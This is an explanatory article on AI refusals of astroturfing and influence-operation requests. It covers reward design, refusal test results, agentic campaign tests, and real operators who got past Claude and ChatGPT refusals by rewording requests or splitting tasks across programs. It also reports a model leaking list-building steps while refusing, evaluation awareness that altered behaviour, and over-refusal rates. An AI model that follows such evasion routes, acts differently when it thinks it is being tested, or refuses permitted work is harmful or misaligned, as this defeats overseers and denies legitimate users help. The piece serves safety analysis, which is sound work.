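A policy can explain what to allow as well as what to refuse. If a group requests a letter template for its supporters, the model might reason that the group is open about its role and that real supporters will decide whether to sign. If the request is for 200 letters from invented people, it might reason that nobody exists to sign them. Training on both cases lets the judge penalise a model that quotes the rule against astroturfing but refuses the template even though it is allowed.

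A model that reasons about an agent's task can also connect evidence from different steps, such as a list of passwords in one file and a schedule of comments in another. An operator can prevent this by dividing the work so that one program asks for a shopkeeper's comment, a second removes anything that sounds like AI, and a third posts it. Each model may then reason correctly from what it is given and still help the campaign. The Bangladeshi operator's system already used different tools to produce text, audio and video.

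### Helping with the harmless part

A flat refusal is often less useful than an answer that meets the user's legitimate needs. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan and colleagues trained models to give the most helpful answer that the safety policy permits. The model first learns from examples that either answer in full, help within limits, or decline and suggest an alternative. During reinforcement learning, one grader gives each answer a score for helpfulness, h, and another gives it a score for safety, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

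r = h × s.

Multiplying the scores means that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of zero. With invented scores, the request for 200 letters might give these results:

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes all 200 letters | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writes 20 letters and adds a warning | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Refuses in one sentence | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Writes one template for real supporters, naming the group | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

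If the user had originally asked for the disclosed template, writing it might score 1.0 and refusing only 0.1. The formula therefore discourages over-refusal without a separate penalty, but developers still have to include enough legitimate requests in training.

Yuan and colleagues designed the method to judge the safety of the answer instead of guessing the user's intentions. This works for instructions on handling a dangerous chemical, where the details in the answer create the danger. It works less well for the shopkeeper's comment, because a grader that saw only the comment would rate it completely safe. To recognise astroturfing, the grader also has to see the request and consider who will appear to have written the comment.

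Partial help can also go wrong when a program makes the request. A person who asks for 200 fake letters and gets a template instead will notice and can read the explanation. A program might post the whole answer, explanation included, as the fox8 accounts did with ChatGPT's refusals. It might also discard the explanation and submit the template under 200 invented names. For automated requests, it may be safer for the model to return a clear error and pause the task until a person has reviewed it.

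### The case against refusing broadly

Anthropic's experience suggests that training models to refuse all political persuasion in bulk would also block legitimate work, though it could spare developers many of these difficult judgements. The company's *Usage policy update* (2025) reports that users found the old ban on campaign and lobbying content also limited policy research, civic education and political writing, so Anthropic narrowed the ban to deception, disruption and voter targeting.

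**Free expression.** Arguing for a view, and asking others to argue for it, is a normal part of democratic politics. A model that declines to help doesn't censor anyone in the legal sense, since people can still write for themselves. But more than a billion people now use AI, and if the few companies that make the leading models all refused the same requests, they could considerably affect what people write. OpenAI defends its limits on campaign use by saying they give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. That is a reason for a temporary rule, but OpenAI doesn't say how the public would know when it should end.

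A ban on bulk political writing hurts campaigners with little money more than rich ones, who can hire writers. The broadband industry could spend millions on its net neutrality campaign, whereas the supporters of the Sydney go-kart track had an AI tool and some spare time. Cheap writing arguably also helps poor campaigners to deceive, which justifies refusing to invent supporters, but not refusing to write to real ones. A volunteer who can't use a model for 500 fake letters can still use it for a good template, a leaflet in Polish or a summary of the council's plans.

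A ban on all false authorship would rule out ghostwriting, such as speeches written for politicians and articles that press officers write for company directors to sign. The usual defence of ghostwriting is that a real person reads the text, puts their name to it and has to answer for it, which an invented professor can't do. OpenAI accordingly allows help with remarks that a person will deliver. A real professor who signs an article written by a drug company is a harder case, because readers know who is answerable but not who is paying. A ban on invented people alone would allow that article, but Anthropic's rule on hidden sponsors would forbid it.

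In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a state ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, partly because authors may fear retaliation. The decision limits governments, not AI companies, but an employee who wants to criticise a powerful local firm may have the same fear. A model can help her leave her name off a letter without helping her pose as 50 employees, which would mislead readers about how many people are speaking.

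A rule about authorship should apply equally to both sides of a political argument, but a trained model may apply it unequally. Suppose a developer takes its examples of deceptive requests from the campaigns it has exposed. Many of those campaigns were Russian, Chinese or Iranian, and one consisted of complaints about data centres. The model could learn to treat criticism of Ukraine or of data centres as a sign of deception, and refuse to help sincere people who hold those views.

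Developers can check whether a model's refusals depend on viewpoint by changing only the viewpoint in a request. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, with refusals as one measure. A similar test for bulk writing would ask for a disclosed letter template supporting a cycle lane and one opposing it, then for letters from 200 invented constituents on each side. The model should write both templates and refuse both sets of letters. Refusing all four requests would also be even-handed, but it would leave each side's real supporters without help, and the side with fewer professional writers would probably be hurt more.

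## How well do refusals hold up, and what must be caught outside the model?

Developers test refusal training by posing as someone planning a deceptive campaign. In these tests, models do very well on single requests but less well in longer conversations. According to the developers' reports on banned accounts, real operators mostly carried on after a model refused their requests.

### Single requests

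Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. Models were expected to decline the harmful requests and help with the legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but one.

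A model that makes no mistakes on 300 harmful prompts could still fail on up to about 1% of similar ones, and an operator whose software sends thousands of requests would soon find some of those. The test also can't detect misuse spread across requests that each look innocent. A prompt asking for one shopkeeper's comment about a cycle lane would belong in the legitimate half of the test, so a model that wrote 500 such comments for one operator, each in a new conversation, would pass every time.

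A model that helps with these 300 legitimate prompts may still refuse other political writing. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on paired prompts from opposing political positions. The model refused 13.5% of them, compared with 4.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to its system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model). Mythos Preview refused both sides at similar rates, but the extra refusals still left more people without help.

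### Longer conversations

Real operators rarely ask for everything at once, so Anthropic also simulated conversations in which someone works towards an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94% of them and Sonnet 4.6 in 90%.

Newer models have similar scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, compares them with earlier models on election requests. Anthropic tested each model with and without the standing instructions it uses on Claude.ai.

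| Model | Harmful single requests handled safely | Longer conversations, without instructions | Longer conversations, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | 99.67% | 90% (±5) | 88% (±6) |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 91% (±4) | 91% (±5) |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 91% (±4) | 87% (±4) |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 88% (±6) | 93% (±5) |

The differences between models are within the margins of error, and the instructions had no consistent effect on the longer conversations. More capable models don't necessarily refuse better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks later, reports that the model did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about influence operations.

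Some refusals fail only in part. In one test of Mythos 5.1, a user kept rephrasing a request for a list of invented supporters. The model kept declining, but in explaining why, it described how to put such a list together. It did better when a user asked for a novel scene with a deceptive phone call about polling places. It helped with the scene but left out the caller's script, which would have worked just as well on real voters.

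A 10% failure rate matters more when an operator can try again. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 52% after seven attempts and 90% after 22. Real attempts aren't independent, because the 10% is an average over different conversations. A model may refuse some requests every time and nearly always comply with others. An answer the graders marked as inappropriate may also contain only part of what the operator wanted.

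### Running a campaign from start to finish

Before releasing Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners, Anthropic tested for the first time whether a model could run an influence operation by itself. The model had tools for using simulated social networks, where it faced moderation and active opposition. In one scenario, the user wanted an astroturfing campaign to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other, messages to inflame divisions between social groups. Each scenario had 70 success criteria.

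To measure the model's ability apart from its refusals, Anthropic ran the test on a "helpful-only" version, which had less training to avoid harm. This version met 59.5% of the criteria in the voting scenario and 42.1% in the other. Anthropic concluded that the helpful-only version would still need a person to direct most steps, and unnamed outside evaluators reached consistent results. The version that partners received scored almost zero because it generally refused at the start.

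The drop from about half of the criteria to almost none is strong evidence that the training works against an operator who states the aim openly. Both scenarios obviously violated Anthropic's usage policy. The test provides no evidence about operators who divide the work among several programs.

Anthropic later revised the test, so the new scores aren't comparable with those percentages. The model now has to run a campaign lasting several weeks on several simulated platforms, which ban accounts and limit how fast they can post. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at three levels of difficulty. These are the helpful-only versions' median scores at the hardest level, out of 32:

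| Model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Anthropic had judged Opus 5 to be well below the level needed for an autonomous operation. Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that the company associates with its higher danger threshold. That threshold describes a model that can run a deceptive operation with less than 10% human oversight, and can build relationships, exploit trust and change beliefs over time without the target noticing. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the model's score was close to the test's maximum. Claude had also played the campaign's targets, and success with them doesn't establish success with a real audience. The fully trained models again refused.

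Refusal is less consistent in other agent tasks. In a test of 112 harmful computer-use tasks, some involving abuse at scale, Mythos 5.1 refused 86% and Opus 5 refused 94%. Anthropic ran this test without the additional safeguards it uses in its products. Anthropic doesn't give a separate figure for fake accounts or comments, so the refusal rate for astroturfing could be higher or lower.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators looked at the model's internal workings as well as its answers. Their scores indicated that in 43% of the transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected one of its choices. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the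 model behave better or worse. The audit covered behaviour in general, so the 43% doesn't apply directly to the influence tests. But a simulated social network may be easy to recognise as a test, and a model that refused more often when tested would look safer than it was.

All these scores come from one company's tests of its own models. They can't be used to rank developers, and they don't show how open-weight models would respond to the same requests.

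### A refused plan that went ahead

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The plan included spreading negative comments about her, accusing her of far-right leanings and stirring up anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped sending requests for a while.

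At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, and this time it helped. The report covered five of the plan's six topics and named a hashtag the operators had launched. OpenAI searched for the hashtag and found small numbers of posts on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot from late October. In November, accounts posted the same memes with a version of the hashtag in more natural Japanese. The posts don't appear to have come from OpenAI's models.

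Hardly anyone saw the campaign's posts. The most popular YouTube video had four views, the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108, and most of the tweets had no likes or replies. According to the user's own report, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, so OpenAI probably found only part of the campaign.

The refusal didn't stop the campaign. It may have caused a delay of up to two weeks, but the operators might have needed that time anyway. The refusal probably doesn't explain the campaign's tiny audience either, since campaigns that did use ChatGPT's writing have often attracted just as little interest. The platforms' removals are a more direct explanation.

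OpenAI learned that the plan had gone ahead because the user came back and pasted in a draft that showed it. OpenAI would have had this evidence even if the model had refused to edit the draft. But a user who kept getting refusals might have stopped using ChatGPT, and OpenAI would then have learned less. Refusing can therefore reduce what a developer learns, though that isn't a good reason for a model to help with a campaign.

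### Rewording the request

The Istanbul company that sold an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia kept using Claude after the model refused. Anthropic calls the operation GTG-84005. The platform combined census figures with millions of voter records to target people in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. It managed about a thousand fake X accounts and supplied rewritten articles to a fake news site. Its operators also produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups.

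Claude refused all or part of several requests, including after it recognised one of the dossiers as material for political defamation. The operators then made their requests sound more innocent and kept working towards the same system. Anthropic eventually found the account through its own detection software and removed it. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale.

Much of this work was programming. Software that schedules posts for a thousand accounts may differ little from software that a large retailer uses to manage its branches' accounts, so the model has to rely heavily on how the customer describes the project. If the description changes but the software doesn't, that is a warning sign. A model can detect this within a conversation, but it may have no record of the earlier refusal once the customer starts a new one.

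The Russian operator who wrote material for a radio station in the Central African Republic also tried to get around Claude's objections. When Claude objected to a political bias in a system for scoring the station's staff, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them. Claude also refused to name real people as militants, which the operator wanted so that the security forces would act against them. The operator then tried framing the story differently. The refusal may have protected those people, but Anthropic's account doesn't establish whether it did.

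### Who can see the campaign?

A model answering one request usually has only that conversation and any files the user provides. The developer, the platforms and outside researchers each have other information:

| | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model in one conversation | The request and any attached files | The user's other accounts, or where the text goes |
| Developer | An account's requests, its sign-in details and similar activity in other accounts | What the operator gets from other companies' models |
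| Platform | Posts, timing and network addresses | The instructions behind the posts |
| Outside researchers | Public posts and websites | Prompts and sign-in details |

If an operator requests 500 comments against a cycle lane, each in a separate conversation, the developer can see that one customer has claimed to be 500 different people, including a nurse and a shopkeeper, who all hold the same opinion. The model can't detect this pattern from a single conversation, however well it judges the comment.

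A developer may see a campaign before any platform does, because operators use the model to choose targets and prepare material. Anthropic says it can no longer observe an operation directly once it goes live. After that, it relies on public posts, other companies' data and published investigations.

### What developers add to refusals

**Classifiers and investigators.** Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for possible violations and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. A classifier can check the user's request, the model's answer or both. One that checks the answer can catch a threat or a false polling date that the model should have refused to write. But a polite comment like the shopkeeper's is as hard for it to judge as for a forum's spam filter, so it has to combine evidence from many requests to recognise a campaign.

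**Monitoring and banning accounts.** Suppose each attempt by an operator has a 10% chance of getting past the model, and each refusal has a 20% chance of leading to a ban. An attempt then succeeds 10% of the time, leads to a ban 18% of the time (20% of the 90% that fail), and leads to another try 72% of the time. The operator's chance of succeeding before a ban is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.18), or about 36%, whereas without bans an operator who kept trying would eventually succeed.

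These figures are invented, but they illustrate how refusals and monitoring support each other: the model has to keep refusing long enough for somebody to notice the attempts. The calculation assumes that a banned operator can't return. The chance of success would rise to 73% if the operator had three accounts that the developer failed to connect, and the Bangladeshi operator had 29 accounts. Developers therefore need to link accounts, for example by finding ones that send identical instructions. After banning an operation, Anthropic often builds new detection software based on how the operation behaved.

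**Matching text to public posts.** A developer can search the web for sentences that its model wrote. OpenAI found exact matches for comments by the Russian Fish Food accounts, and Anthropic found text from Claude on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state news outlet. A match confirms that someone posted the text and can help investigators identify accounts and estimate how many people saw it. The method works less well if the operator edits or translates the text, or posts it in a private group.

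When one company shares web addresses, account names and technical details, others can use them to find the rest of an operation. On 11 September 2025, websites belonging to the French advertising agency LKM Company published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Investigators also found a technical identifier that tied about 70 apparently independent sites to one hosting account. Anthropic published the identifier and a sample of the site names so that other companies could act. Such evidence can help platforms remove accounts regardless of which model wrote their posts.

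Developers also receive evidence from outside. Anthropic first identified the operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative group INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner. Shared lists of web addresses and accounts go out of date because operators can buy new ones, so a description of how an operation behaves may remain useful for longer.

### What monitoring costs honest users

A developer can't compare this week's requests with last month's unless it keeps a record of them. Customers must let Anthropic retain their data for 30 days to use Claude Fable 5, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Whatever the rule's purpose, a 30-day record would be long enough to connect the refused plan against Takaichi with the later progress report. It would be too short for a campaign that takes several months to prepare, unless the developer stored warnings about an account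 separately.

Investigators may also read messages unrelated to a campaign. While investigating a romance scam in Cambodia, OpenAI found that some users had identified themselves as scam workers, for example by giving "scammer" as their occupation in a request for tax advice. This was useful evidence against a criminal group, but a system that can find such a request can also find an honest person's questions about debt, illness or politics.

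False alarms make monitoring more intrusive. Suppose a developer has 100 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to operators, and its monitoring catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging one innocent account in 10,000. It would flag 900 operators and about 10,000 innocent people. Banning every flagged account automatically would be unfair, but checking them by hand would mean reading thousands of innocent people's private conversations. A developer can reduce the intrusion by first checking for patterns that software can detect without a person reading the text, such as hundreds of identical instructions from supposedly unrelated accounts.

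Some warning signs also apply to vulnerable users. The Iranian propagandists Anthropic caught had used foreign phone numbers and VPNs, services that hide a user's location, because Claude isn't available in Iran. An Iranian dissident might do the same. Anthropic identified the propagandists with other evidence, such as their descriptions of their jobs and official branding on their documents. Because developers sometimes share findings with authorities, a mistaken identification could do a user more harm than losing an account.

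### Moving to another model

An operator can avoid both refusals and monitoring by running an open-weight model on their own computers. The Chinese user's reports described an organisation that had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts and used locally run models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI could ban the user from ChatGPT but could not block access to the local models. Someone with a model's files can also train it further to stop refusing.

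An operator who switches models may lose little quality in short comments, since old and small models have also been persuasive in experiments. Refusals by the most capable models offer limited protection when much weaker models can do the job.

Running a whole campaign is more demanding. The wide range of scores in Anthropic's agent test suggests that an operator forced to use a weaker model would have to do more of the work themselves. But this advantage may not last, since open-weight models are improving too, and one already ran the coordinated accounts in the USC simulation.

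Some operators stay with hosted models. The Bangladeshi operator kept changing Claude accounts, and the Iranian groups worked around a national block. Even the Chinese user, whose colleagues had local models, returned to ChatGPT for editing. These operators evidently thought the hosted models were worth some risk and inconvenience. As long as that is true, developers can make deception harder and sometimes catch the people behind it.

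### Does refusal reduce the total harm?

The published cases probably make refusals look less effective than they are, because threat reports describe people who persisted. If a restaurant owner asks a model for ten fake reviews and gives up when it refuses and offers to write an honest email to customers instead, there is no campaign to investigate. A refusal may be enough to stop a casual user, particularly if it comes with an easy legitimate alternative.

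The number of campaigns that refusals stop can overstate the harm they prevent. Suppose refusals stop 30 of 100 planned campaigns, but those 30 would have reached only 5% of the combined audience. If the other 70 switched to another model with no loss of quality, refusals would reduce the total audience by 5%. The largest campaigns tend to have money, staff and distribution channels, so they are also the best able to replace a model that refuses their requests.

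For those operators, the evidence suggests that refusals mostly add work and make detection easier. An operator who rewords a request five times leaves the developer five attempts to examine. Refusals can also expose a campaign publicly, as they did with the fox8 accounts. These traces are useful only if someone reviews them and the operator can't return the next day.

Refusals probably prevent more harm when a substitute is hard to find or a single answer could injure someone. If a model refuses to run an entire campaign, the operator must find another capable agent or do the work themselves. Refusing to name people as militants may protect them even if the rest of the propaganda goes ahead. Refusing to write a polite comment about a cycle lane prevents much less harm, because the operator or almost any other model could write it.

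Developers could measure some of this from their own records. After a refusal, they could count how many accounts drop the subject, how many reword the request and how many seem to return under another name. They could also compare users who received a flat refusal with users who received a legitimate alternative. But the records wouldn't show whether someone who dropped the subject had given up or switched to an open-weight model.
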